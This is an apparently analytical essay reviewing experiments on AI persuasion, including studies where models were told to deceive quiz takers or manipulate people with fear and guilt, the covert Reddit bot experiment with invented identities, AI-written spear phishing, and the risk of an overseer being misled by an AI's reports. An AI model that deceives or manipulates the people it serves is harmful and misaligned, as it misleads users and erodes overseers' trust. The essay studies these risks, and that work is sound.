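A 10-point shift is hard to judge without knowing how well a human persuader would do in the same chat. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They recruited 1,242 people through Prolific, assigning 888 to take a quiz and 354 to act as persuaders. Each quiz taker answered ten two-choice questions on trivia, common misconceptions and future events, either alone, while chatting with a human persuader, or while chatting with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader had secret instructions to steer the quiz taker towards either the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned it for persuading quiz takers successfully.

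Quiz takers chose the answer Claude recommended 67.5% of the time and the answer a human recommended 59.9% of the time. The gap was smaller when the persuader was truthful (88.6% for Claude and 85.1% for humans) than when the persuader was deceptive. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude deceived them and 35.4% of the time when a human did. Those rates include wrong answers people would have given unaided, but Claude's deceptive advice did lower accuracy compared with people who worked alone.

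Claude's influence faded during the quiz, while the human persuaders' did not. Liu and colleagues link this to quiz takers noticing that the AI was unreliable. The finding is useful for understanding people who use the same system repeatedly, though ten questions in one sitting is very brief exposure.

The human persuaders in the quiz were crowdworkers, and professionals might do better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with much stronger human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. These persuaders included 87 winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) and 19 professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. The debaters chose the policy questions, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes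 of up to £1,000.

The AI systems still beat all four groups, leading ordinary crowdworkers by 8.2 points, the tournament winners by 5.6, the debaters by 4.6 and the canvassers by 5.9. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. Forcing the AI to write as briefly and slowly as a debater did close it, and cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants were poor at telling which claims were false, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

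The experts in this paper did the persuading, and the people they and the AI tried to persuade were all Prolific participants. Beating a debating champion at persuading crowdworkers does not show that an AI could persuade the champion. The AI's lead over the human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and a still large 5.4 points among those who knew more. This difference hints at how better-informed targets might respond, but even the better-informed participants were members of the public rather than people who handle the issue for a living.

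### Petitions and donations

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which 14,779 UK adults talked with leading models about one of eight causes and could then sign a real petition, with their name and email address, or give money to the organisation behind it. The conversations had sizeable effects on both opinions and actions. However, Hackenburg and colleagues summarise the work as showing that a conversation's effect on opinion can be uncorrelated with its effect on action, and that the dense, factual style that changes opinions best is less effective at getting people to act.

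This is a problem for anyone who uses opinion tests to screen models for danger. Suppose one prompt moves opinions by 12 points and raises petition signing by 3 percentage points, while another moves opinions by 8 points and raises signing by 10 percentage points. A developer who measured only opinion would judge the first prompt more dangerous, even though the second leads more people to sign.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested action directly in their last experiment. They worked with a British fundraising firm whose canvassers had collected £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants received a £1 bonus, talked with either one of 18 canvassers or Claude Opus 4.6, and decided how much of the bonus to donate. A control group discussed something unrelated. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the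 AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI's advantage over the canvassers came both from more people donating (6 percentage points more) and from larger gifts.

The donations were real, which makes them stronger evidence than opinion ratings on a slider. They were also tiny, and the researchers had given participants the money a few minutes earlier. Someone in that position has no strong reason to resist giving 30p to a famous charity and loses little by doing so. The experiment shows that the AI's advantage holds for a cheap, respectable action as well as for opinions, but whether it would hold for an expensive or shameful action is still unknown.

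In September 2026 the researchers contacted all the participants again. Among the 2,782 people from the opinion experiments who replied, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another pound about four and a half months after the first, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. A campaign that talks to each voter once, long before polling day, would therefore keep little of its initial effect, but the decay matters less for fraud, where the effect needs to last only until the payment goes through.

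### Google DeepMind's study of manipulation

Most of the experiments above measure persuasion of any kind. Akbulut and colleagues set out to study manipulation, and not only in politics. They tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies, one for each combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country. The studies had 3,590 participants in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

About a third of the participants turned over information cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had a hidden goal. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to pursue the goal with specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and pressure to conform. In the other half, they gave it the goal without any tactics and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

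The tasks differed by subject:

- In the policy studies, participants discussed a national question such as facial recognition by the police or, in India, replacing farm subsidies with cash. They could then sign a petition and donate some or all of a bonus (£3, $3 or ₹180) to a campaign group.
- In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser, and stake a small real bonus on their choice.
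- In the health studies, they picked a complaint, such as poor sleep, and compared two supplements. They could then ask to see a health adviser, and give up part of their bonus for a few days' supply.

The researchers invented the campaign groups, the funds and the supplements, and participants could not leave the browser window to look them up. The debriefing explained the deception.

Akbulut and colleagues measured belief change with two yes-or-no outcomes. If a participant began neutral or on the persuader's side, their belief counted as strengthened if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the persuader's end of the scale. If they began on the other side, their belief counted as flipped if they crossed the midpoint. Under this rule, a shift from 49 to 51 is a flip but a shift from 10 to 45 is not, so the results cannot be compared with the average shifts in the political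 experiments. The percentages below come from the paper's counts and combine the three countries.

| Outcome | AI told to manipulate | AI given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
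| Finance: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for supplement | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The AI had its largest effects in finance, where it nearly tripled the share of people whose belief grew stronger, and the share whose belief flipped rose from about a third to nearly two thirds. In policy it changed beliefs and increased petition signing, but the difference in donations was small enough to be due to chance. In health the AI beat the cards only at flipping beliefs, and only when the researchers had told it to manipulate. When they gave it only the goal, it strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

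Adding manipulative tactics made little difference. In the policy conversations, 30% of the model's replies contained at least one such tactic when the researchers had asked for them, and 9% when they had not. Yet the two versions of the AI differed detectably on only three of the twelve outcomes. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less success, though it is unclear from the correlation alone whether they put people off or the model used them more on people who were already resisting.

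Of the three measures that involved money, only the staked bonus in finance changed clearly, and it is a strange measure of harm. A participant who staked £1 could end with £2, £1 or 50p. If the three outcomes were equally likely, the stake would be worth about £1.17 on average, so a sensible person might well accept. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking to the model may have helped people engage with the technical details of the task, in which case some of the apparent manipulation was teaching.

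The way the researchers counted signatures also complicates the petition result. Participants saw a petition that matched their own final view, but only signatures that matched the persuader's goal counted. The AI could therefore raise the count just by changing people's minds, so some of the rise from 34% to 40% would appear even if it had no influence on how willing people were to sign a petition.

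The ranking of health, finance and policy depends on the cards as well as on the AI. The health cards carried reviews, supposedly from a focus group, and changed more minds than the finance and policy cards. Participants in the health studies also found the model less helpful and more repetitive, perhaps because its safety training restrains what it says about health. Gemini 3 Pro was not very good at manipulating people about their health when compared with convincing reviews, but this does not show that people are hard to manipulate on the subject.

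### Why India looks different

Akbulut and colleagues compared the countries in pairs on every outcome. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 tests. The UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of the 12 tests in the paper's tables. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more willing to sign, ask for advice or pay, even though fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. The researchers conclude that findings from one place may not hold in another.

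The conclusion is probably right, but these tests do not establish it. They combine everyone in a country, including the third who never spoke to the AI, and compare how often each outcome occurred. Suppose that in one country 10% of people donate after reading the cards and 15% after talking to the AI, while in another the figures are 30% and 35%. The countries would differ enormously in such a test, although the AI's effect is 5 points in both. Showing that the AI persuades Indians more or less than Britons requires a comparison of the effects themselves:

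$$\left(\bar{Y}^{\text{AI}}_{\text{India}} - \bar{Y}^{\text{cards}}_{\text{India}}\right) - \left(\bar{Y}^{\text{AI}}_{\text{UK}} - \bar{Y}^{\text{cards}}_{\text{UK}}\right)$$

where each $\bar{Y}$ is the share of a group that showed the outcome. Even this difference would be hard to attribute to the people, since Indian participants discussed other policies, chose between other funds and had a bonus worth a different amount to them.

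Differences in the raw rates still matter to a regulator who wants to know how many people will act. If 30% of a population donates to unfamiliar groups even when no AI is involved, fraudsters can get money there more easily, however much the chatbot raises that rate.

### Who takes part and how they behave

Crowdworkers are an unrepresentative sample of the public. *Evaluating Online Labor Markets for Experimental Research* (Berinsky, Huber and Lenz, 2012) found that American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, then the platform most researchers used, were younger and more liberal than people in national surveys. But they were often closer to the public than the student volunteers and other local recruits that political scientists had relied on before. Prolific and its competitors have since taken over much of this work and can supply samples that match the population on a few traits, such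 as age and sex.

Matching on age and sex does not correct for traits that researchers deliberately select for. Hackenburg and colleagues admitted only adults fluent in English, and in the 2025 experiments they turned away anyone who failed a short writing test. In 2026 they used a language model to screen for engagement. These are sensible ways to get good data, but they also remove people who are confused, exhausted or barely paying attention, some of whom may be the easiest for a manipulator to influence.

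The participants who remain are practised. The three opinion experiments of 2026 drew 16,088 conversations from 4,055 people, or about four each. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over humans held in people's first sessions, so practice does not seem to explain the lead. But by their fourth conversation, participants will have guessed that someone is trying to persuade them, which a target in daily life may not realise.

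Experiments on paid participants measure the effect of persuasion on people who have already agreed to listen, attention that a persuader would normally have to earn. Participants received about £12 an hour and typically spent 14 minutes in a political conversation, which few people would do with an unknown chatbot in their free time. Akbulut's control group had to turn over all six cards before moving on.

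People in these experiments also know that somebody is studying them. Liu and colleagues warned quiz takers that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its advice might not help. A fraudster would not give that warning. In two of their subject areas, Akbulut and colleagues instead presented the task as a trial of a new financial or health platform. But even participants who believe such a story know that a research platform sent them there, and they expect it to protect them from harm. Someone who would never send money to an unknown campaign group might do so in a study, because a university or company seems to vouch for the group.

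Participants may also report a change of mind out of politeness. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness is a hard way to explain an effect still visible months later. Their argument is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained, but the other 11 points may have been real changes of opinion that faded, or partly politeness, and the follow-up cannot separate the two.

The stakes were low in all of these studies. Participants in Akbulut's policy studies could give away at most £3, and nobody risked a job, a friendship or a prison sentence.

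### Participants who are not people

A newer problem is that some participants may be AI systems. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built a program that took surveys while playing a consistent invented person. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. Such a program costs a few cents per survey, and the fee for a human participant is many times that, so people have a clear financial incentive to use one.

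Westwood showed what is possible but did not measure how common it is. Zhang, Xu and Alvero report in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025) that about a third of the online participants they surveyed admitted to having used a language model for written answers. A persuasion test consists largely of written answers, so it seems more exposed to this problem than a tick-box questionnaire.

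Programs posing as participants could bias the measured effect in either direction. Suppose the true effect is 10 points and one participant in ten is a program. If the programs don't respond to the persuader, the measured effect falls to $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ points. If they are agreeable, as chatbots plausibly are, and move 40 points, it rises to $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 40 = 13$ points. The persuader may also behave differently, since Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics about twice as often when Akbulut and colleagues had it talk to simulated participants.

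As precautions, Liu and colleagues threatened to exclude anyone who used a search engine or an AI tool, and in 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting. Disabling pasting stops a person from pasting in a chatbot's reply, but it doesn't stop a program that types. Live matching with human persuaders probably helped, because both sides had to be online in the same four-hour window and reply within minutes, although a program could do that too. A donation of real money is harder to fake than an opinion, but an automated participant would presumably keep the pound, which would make the measured effect on donations too low.

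### How far the replication defence reaches

Survey experiments in political science suggest that crowdworker samples can give results similar to national ones, even though crowdworkers are unusual, as critics often point out. *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* (Coppock, 2019) found similar results in convenience and national samples across 15 replications. *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) examined why the averages agreed so well, using 27 pairs of original experiments and replications with over 100,000 responses. The main reason appears to be that most treatments moved most kinds of people by about the same amount, and a panel's make-up hardly matters when effects are this uniform.

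The AI experiments fit this pattern fairly well. In 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues divided their participants into 49 overlapping groups by age, politics, personality and other traits, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of them. Of the 14 traits they tested, only prior knowledge and prior opinion clearly changed the size of the lead. The complaint about unrepresentative crowdworkers is therefore a weak objection to a claim such as "this model moves British adults by about 10 points in a ten-minute chat".

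Prior opinion is the trait most likely to distort such an estimate. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive AI they could assemble moved opponents by 26.5 points but participants overall by 15.9, partly because people who already agree have little room to move. A left-leaning panel will contain too many opponents of right-wing positions and too few opponents of left-wing ones. Researchers can easily correct for this because they ask for everyone's opinion at the start.

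The defence weakens quickly beyond the general public. The replications compared one broad sample of adults with another, and neither sample contained enough ministers, psychiatric patients or security engineers to show how such people differ. Equal effects on men and women, or on graduates and non-graduates, don't imply equal effects on people who work professionally on the topic being discussed.

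Conversation creates a difficulty that these replications mostly did not face. In a typical survey experiment, everyone in the treatment group reads the same paragraph. A chatbot replies to what each participant writes, so a specialist who asks three hard questions receives a different treatment from a participant who types "ok", even if both would respond identically to the same text. This could make the specialist harder to persuade, if the model runs out of good answers, or it could give them better arguments than anyone else saw.

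The replications also used the same outcome and setting. They show that survey-measured opinions respond similarly in two samples. This is compatible with the weak link between opinions and petitions, and with the gap between American voters and Canadian or Polish ones. Nationally representative samples would not have strengthened that link or closed that gap.

### What these experiments can say about each threat model

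Experiments on paid online participants are most useful for studying mass political influence, where the participants are among the targets and several teams have found effects of similar size with different models. Using crowdworkers does not prevent a rough estimate of this threat. The main unknowns are whether people will have such conversations with AI outside a study, and whether repeated conversations would sustain an effect that otherwise mostly fades within months.

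The evidence on fraud is suggestive. An AI persuaded strangers to give real money more often than professionals did, and Akbulut's participants gave to campaign groups that did not exist. But the sums were trivial, the researchers vouched for the recipients, and the AI did not clearly increase donations in Akbulut's policy studies. Donations from a £1 bonus also cannot identify the rare person credulous enough to hand over their savings, because that person and a merely generous participant would both give £1.

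These experiments provide almost no evidence about vulnerable users. The screening excludes some of them, a single short conversation cannot create dependence, and a bad answer on most of the topics does little damage. Akbulut and colleagues list mental health, companionship and romance among the settings that future studies might cover.

The only result relevant to officials and experts is that AI had a smaller lead among better-informed members of the public. This suggests that knowledge offers some protection against being out-argued, but a minister knows far more about a bill than anyone in that sample and has advisers, a party and a career to consider. The AI's effect on a minister could be close to zero, or it could be large if the minister has come to trust the chatbot for briefings.

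The quiz by Liu and colleagues comes closest to the position of an overseer, who must repeatedly decide whether to believe what an AI system reports. Deceptive advice appeared to work nearly half the time, but that figure includes mistakes people would have made unaided, and the advice lost influence as people caught on. An overseer might do better with training and logs to consult, or worse if errors come to light only weeks later. There is no comparable result for insiders with access to model weights. The closest evidence in these studies is crowdworkers clicking a suspicious link in Phuong's tests, but clicking carried no risk for them, whereas an insider who copied out a model could go to prison.

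## Evidence from outside the survey panel: campaigns, forums and fraud

Researchers who pay participants have an audience before the persuasion starts, but a campaign or a fraudster has to find one. Even in the donation study, where Hackenburg and colleagues found an AI more effective than professional canvassers, the canvassers did not have to get a stranger to stop and listen, which is a hard part of their usual job.

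### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), divided persuasion into two steps. A person first has to receive a message, which means coming across it and taking it in. Only then can they accept or reject it. The chance that a message persuades someone is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{persuaded}) = P(\text{receive}) \times P(\text{accept} \mid \text{receive})$$

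Survey experiments ensure that nearly everyone receives the message, then measure how many people accept it. This is harmless if everyone is equally likely to receive the message outside the experiment, but Zaller argued that they are not. People who follow politics closely receive more messages and are also better at rejecting those that clash with their views.

| Political awareness | Receive | Accept if received | Persuaded |
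|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Middling | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| High | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |

In a paid experiment, the least aware group would look by far the most persuadable. In a real campaign, the moderately aware group would change its views most, and the least aware would change about as little as the experts. So a researcher who reweights experimental results to match an electorate can measure every acceptance rate correctly and still misjudge whom a campaign will persuade.

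### What an audience costs

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) used the two steps to compare the cost of persuading voters by chatbot with that of ordinary campaigning. They measured acceptance in two experiments on Prolific, then tried to recruit an audience outside the platform.

The first experiment had 5,198 participants and one topic, whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. Some participants discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which introduced itself as either an AI or a human. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he supported the policy, and a placebo group watched something unrelated. The chatbot raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the video raised it by 0.35. Posing as a human made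 no difference to the chatbot's effect. Five weeks later, among the 3,412 people who answered again, the effects were 0.21 for the chatbot and 0.20 for the video.

The second experiment, with 5,267 people, covered three issues and compared a newer model with real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot did no better than the adverts, and it did slightly worse on one of the two outcome measures.

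To turn these results into costs, Chen and colleagues started with the effect that remained after a month, about 5 percentage points for both chatbot and video. They then had to guess how much of the video's effect would survive outside a survey, where viewers pay less attention. Twelve academics and campaign practitioners gave estimates for YouTube adverts that viewers cannot skip, ranging from 1% to 60% with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1%, which leaves an effect of 0.05 percentage points, or one person persuaded per 2,000 showings. At the $50 per thousand showings that practitioners reported from the 2024 election, persuading one person costs $100.

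To find people to talk to the chatbot, the team bought adverts on Meta's platforms that invited people to have a conversation. The first set cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. A second set, which offered a $1 reward, produced 102. The team also hired people on Prolific.

| Route | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
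| Chatbot, via Meta advert | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, via Meta advert with $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, via Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The comparison strongly favours the chatbot, because it assumes that adverts keep 1% of their survey effect while chatbots keep all of theirs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they noticed that the people who came from Meta engaged less than those from Prolific. The result is very sensitive to the assumption. If adverts keep a fraction $r$ of their effect, the cost per person persuaded is

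$$\frac{\$0.05}{0.05 \times r} = \frac{\$1}{r}$$

At the median expert's estimate of $r$, 14%, the adverts cost about $7 per persuaded voter. They are cheaper than the cheapest chatbot route once $r$ exceeds about 2%. Google's price range of $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand showings would reduce the adverts' cost to between $5 and $16 even at 1%. The figures of $48 to $74 are therefore a best case for the chatbot, and on most of the experts' estimates the adverts were much cheaper. These sums also count someone who changed their mind about college fees as a "persuaded voter", although changing a vote is much harder.

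The study has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports the published figures as $48 to $75 for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods, with 5,150 participants in the first experiment. The conclusion is still that traditional methods are easier to scale up.

Chatbot campaigns are hard to scale because few people accept the invitation to talk. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert with the reward, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If 5% of those change their minds, the campaign persuades about 4.4 people for every 10,000 who see the invitation. On the pessimistic assumption, the YouTube advert persuades 5 per 10,000. A conversation that is a hundred times as effective as an advert loses its advantage if only one person in a hundred agrees to have it. Recruiting through Prolific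 avoids this problem, but Prolific has only about 110,000 active American users, so a campaign that hired all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters at the same 5% rate.

Models have become more persuasive since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 Prolific participants. In the first of its two experiments, the models increased support for the college-fees policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short human video. On the minimum wage, the models' effect was 13.6 points. The researchers had no working human video for that issue, so they reweighted the 9.7-point result from the 2025 experiment to match their new participants, which lowered it to 5.9. Reweighting can therefore change a benchmark considerably, even between two samples from the same platform.

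If an improvement of this size raises acceptance by half and the gain lasts, the cheapest chatbot route falls from $48 to $32 per person persuaded. This helps a campaign less than one might expect, because 99% of people would still ignore the invitation.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich studied persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where users post an opinion and invite others to dispute it. A poster who changes their mind can award a "delta" to the comment responsible, so the forum has its own record of who persuaded whom.

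According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, researchers used bot accounts to post AI-written comments in a Reddit forum for months without telling its users or moderators. One model guessed each poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, and another used these guesses to tailor its reply. The moderators found that the accounts had claimed false identities, including those of a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

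The researchers' draft paper claimed that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, puts the accounts at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. A percentile is only a rank, and if most users rarely or never earn a delta, the forum's award for changing someone's view, even a modest success rate will beat nearly all of them. The human comparison was also loosely controlled, since ordinary users choose which posts to answer and many write only a line or two. People who post on r/changemyview did not know an AI was arguing with them, which makes them more realistic targets than survey participants, but they had already said they were open to persuasion, so the AI did not have to get unwilling people to listen.

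Linch compares the result with an internal OpenAI test, in which contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human arguments like those on the forum. He takes the gap as a sign that laboratory tests understate how persuasive a model can be. He may be right, but the two percentiles measure different things. OpenAI's contractors judged how persuasive an argument looked, and Chen and colleagues point out that such judgements rarely correlate with how much an argument persuades people. The bots on Reddit could also lie about who they were.

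The moderators complained to the university and asked the researchers not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer announced formal legal demands. The university then said the researchers had decided on their own not to publish the results. The experiment closest to real conditions has therefore left only a draft that was never peer reviewed, and nobody outside the team can properly check its claims.

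The researchers defended the work as low-risk and said a university ethics committee had approved it. They hoped it would help forums protect themselves against malicious uses of AI. The moderators called the work "psychological manipulation", and it broke the forum's rules against bots and undisclosed AI comments.

Linch calls the study unethical but finds it more informative for that reason, because a malicious persuader would not ask permission or tell the truth either. People who consent to a study of persuasion know that someone may try to persuade them, which could easily change how they respond. Without consent, though, researchers cannot screen out people whom the experiment might hurt, such as an assault survivor who confides in an invented fellow survivor. They also cannot debrief the many people who read a thread without posting in it. A secret experiment also gives a forum's members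 good reason to suspect strangers, so a second study there would measure a warier population.

A partial solution is to get participants' consent in advance without telling them when the persuasion attempt will come or what form it will take. The attempt then reaches them during their daily lives, when they have other things to attend to. This loses some realism because the sample excludes people who would refuse to join, but researchers can still screen and debrief participants.

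### Phishing trials

Phishing suits this approach well because researchers can send the messages to volunteers' ordinary inboxes. A phishing message impersonates a trustworthy sender to get the recipient to click a link or hand over a password. The click rate combines reception and acceptance, because it counts a failed attempt whether the recipient never opens the email or opens it and recognizes the deception.

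Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, divided 101 participants into four groups:

| Email received | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email (control group) | 12% |
| Personalised, by human experts | 54% |
| Personalised, by AI alone | 54% |
| Personalised, by AI with human help | 56% |

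The gap between the AI's emails and the generic ones is far too large to be chance. The tie between the AI and the experts is much less certain, because with about 25 people per group, the data are compatible with either side leading by nearly 30 percentage points.

The control group also limits what the 42-point gap can show, because the gap is between personalised and generic emails, and human experts achieved the same gain. The trial is evidence that personalised phishing works and that an AI can produce it without help. The danger is mainly that AI lowers the cost, so a criminal who could once afford to target a few hundred people individually might now target a few hundred thousand.

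Personalisation added only less than half a point in the political experiments. The difference from email may arise because paid participants read a political argument whether or not it seems written for them, while people open an email only if it looks relevant.

In 2025 Heiding worked with the news agency Reuters on a trial with 108 older volunteers in the United States. About 11% of them, or around a dozen people, clicked a link in an AI-written email. With a sample this small, the true rate for similar volunteers could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 18%. The trial is valuable because it directly tested older people, one of the main groups feared to be at risk of fraud.

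It had no comparison group, however. Without older people who received emails written by humans, the 11% cannot show whether AI makes phishing more dangerous to them. Nor does it show that older people are safer than the participants who received personalised emails in the 2024 trial, over half of whom clicked, because the emails and the recruitment were different. Comparing the age groups would take a trial that sends the same emails to older and younger people, and separating out the AI's contribution would take human-written emails for both. (Phishing tests on employees, whose firms train them and filter their mail, are another matter again.)

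A click is also only the first step in a fraud. In a trial with 108 people and a click rate of 11%, about 12 people would click. If one in fifty of them went on to lose money (an invented figure), the expected number of victims would be about 0.24, and no ethical trial would let the fraud be completed. Phishing trials can compare how often different messages and populations produce clicks, but data on the size of losses has to come from police, banks and victims.

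### The dispute over missing effects

If AI systems out-persuade professionals, the effects should be visible outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for them after the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found hardly any. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, with about 90% of the spending by Republicans, who lost badly. In key races the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points, whereas a late swing caused by the AI adverts would have made the polls overestimate them. A few campaigns also used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. One reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied and only 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

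He was no more impressed by foreign influence operations. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments make persuasion easy. Participants have volunteered their attention, probably do not hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI by default. Simon (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. He accepts the experimental results but thinks that persuasion is the easy part, and that the difficulty of getting people's attention will limit these systems for the foreseeable future.

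The reply rate to the text messages is the best of this evidence because it comes from unpaid voters and is close to the 0.9% that Chen and colleagues found two years earlier with a different kind of invitation. These two figures suggest, but do not establish, that about one or two in a hundred voters respond when invited to talk to a political chatbot.

The adverts are weaker evidence. The experiments found that AI persuades well in conversation, where it can answer objections and present many facts. Viewers can't converse with an AI-generated advert, so there is little reason to expect it to persuade them better than one made by a film crew. The polling argument is weaker still, because polls miss by several points for other reasons, such as who agrees to answer them.

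One objection to this evidence is that real influence would be hard to detect, and the arithmetic supports this up to a point. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters, 1.7% of them reply, and the chatbot changes the minds of 5% of those who reply, the lasting effect that Chen and colleagues assumed. The campaign has then persuaded 850 people, or 0.085% of those it texted. That could decide a very close race, but it is nearly fifty times smaller than the polling error of 2026, so no poll would detect it.

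The published record of influence operations includes only those that somebody caught, and clumsy ones are easier to catch. OpenAI's first report also dates from 2024, when the models were weaker. The Zurich experiment suggests that people can't count on spotting AI accounts themselves. Reddit says it detected many of the fake accounts, but the bots posted arguments in a busy, moderated forum for months, and its members learned of the experiment from the moderators' announcement.

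The reply does not justify the more dramatic fears, though. At a response rate of 1.7% and an effect of 5 points, a campaign that texted every voter in the country would shift opinion by less than a tenth of a point. A one-point swing would require a fifth of the electorate to talk to the chatbot. An influence big enough to transform elections would be hard to miss, so its absence from the results is decent evidence that it did not happen in 2026. Linch reaches a similar view, giving more weight to the weak effects in the world than to the strong ones in experiments. He places current AI persuasion, broadly defined, somewhere between the median person and the median professional.

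Campaigns could settle much of this with an experiment that randomises voters after they reply to a text. Half of those who reply would talk to a chatbot about the candidate, and the other half would talk to one about something harmless. The participants would be exactly the people a chatbot campaign reaches, so no proxy would be needed. If the true effect is 5 percentage points, about 1,600 people per group are enough, provided they all answer a later survey. At a reply rate of 1.7%, the campaign would have to send about 185,000 texts. Texting voters at random and comparing them with voters who hear nothing would require a much larger sample. Because nearly everyone ignores the text, the same effect would average only 0.085 percentage points across everyone texted, and detecting that reliably would take about 5.4 million voters in each group.

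Only persuaders who have to approach strangers struggle to get attention. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025, all of whom started the conversation themselves. Someone who asks an assistant which candidate has the better record on health care will read the answer. Chen, Kalla and Le warn that a malicious actor who gained control of such a system could exploit this dependence for mass persuasion. Tadepalli deliberately leaves aside the related case of an AI that controls what a platform recommends. For a persuader in either position, the first term in Zaller's product is already close to 1, as it is in a paid experiment, so the low reply rates of 2026 are no reason to expect such a persuader to have little effect.

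## Experiments on experts and officials

The debaters and canvassers in the paid-participant experiments were expert persuaders. An expert target, by contrast, is a professional whom somebody tries to persuade in their own field, such as a finance official deciding on a tax rule or a doctor choosing a diagnosis. A regulator who is bad at debating might still quickly spot a false claim about banks.

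In the main experiments on officials, researchers showed them study results or messages prepared by humans, not AI, and measured whether the officials changed their minds. These experiments are evidence on whether officials respond to a message roughly as the public does, but they can't show how good a chatbot would be at persuading a minister.

### Why expertise could cut either way

In a standard model of learning, a person moves part of the way from their old belief towards a new piece of evidence. The fraction depends on how unsure they were and on how unreliable the evidence looks to them:

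$$k = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{belief}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{belief}} + \sigma^2_{\text{evidence}}}$$

Here $k$ is the fraction of the distance they move, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation that expresses uncertainty. On this account, knowledge makes people harder to persuade. Suppose an argument with an uncertainty of 10 points points to a position 20 points from someone's current belief. A layperson whose own uncertainty is 15 points moves about 14 points, while an expert whose uncertainty is 5 points moves only 4.

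But an expert can also tell strong evidence from weak. If the argument rests on an excellent study, with an uncertainty of 5 points, the expert moves 10 points. If it rests on a poor one, with an uncertainty of 20, the expert moves about 1. The layperson can't tell the two studies apart and moves 14 points either way. So an expert may be fairly easy to persuade with good evidence and almost impossible to persuade with bad, and an experiment that averaged the two would hide this difference. An AI that invented a convincing study would move the expert by the larger amount until the expert checked the study.

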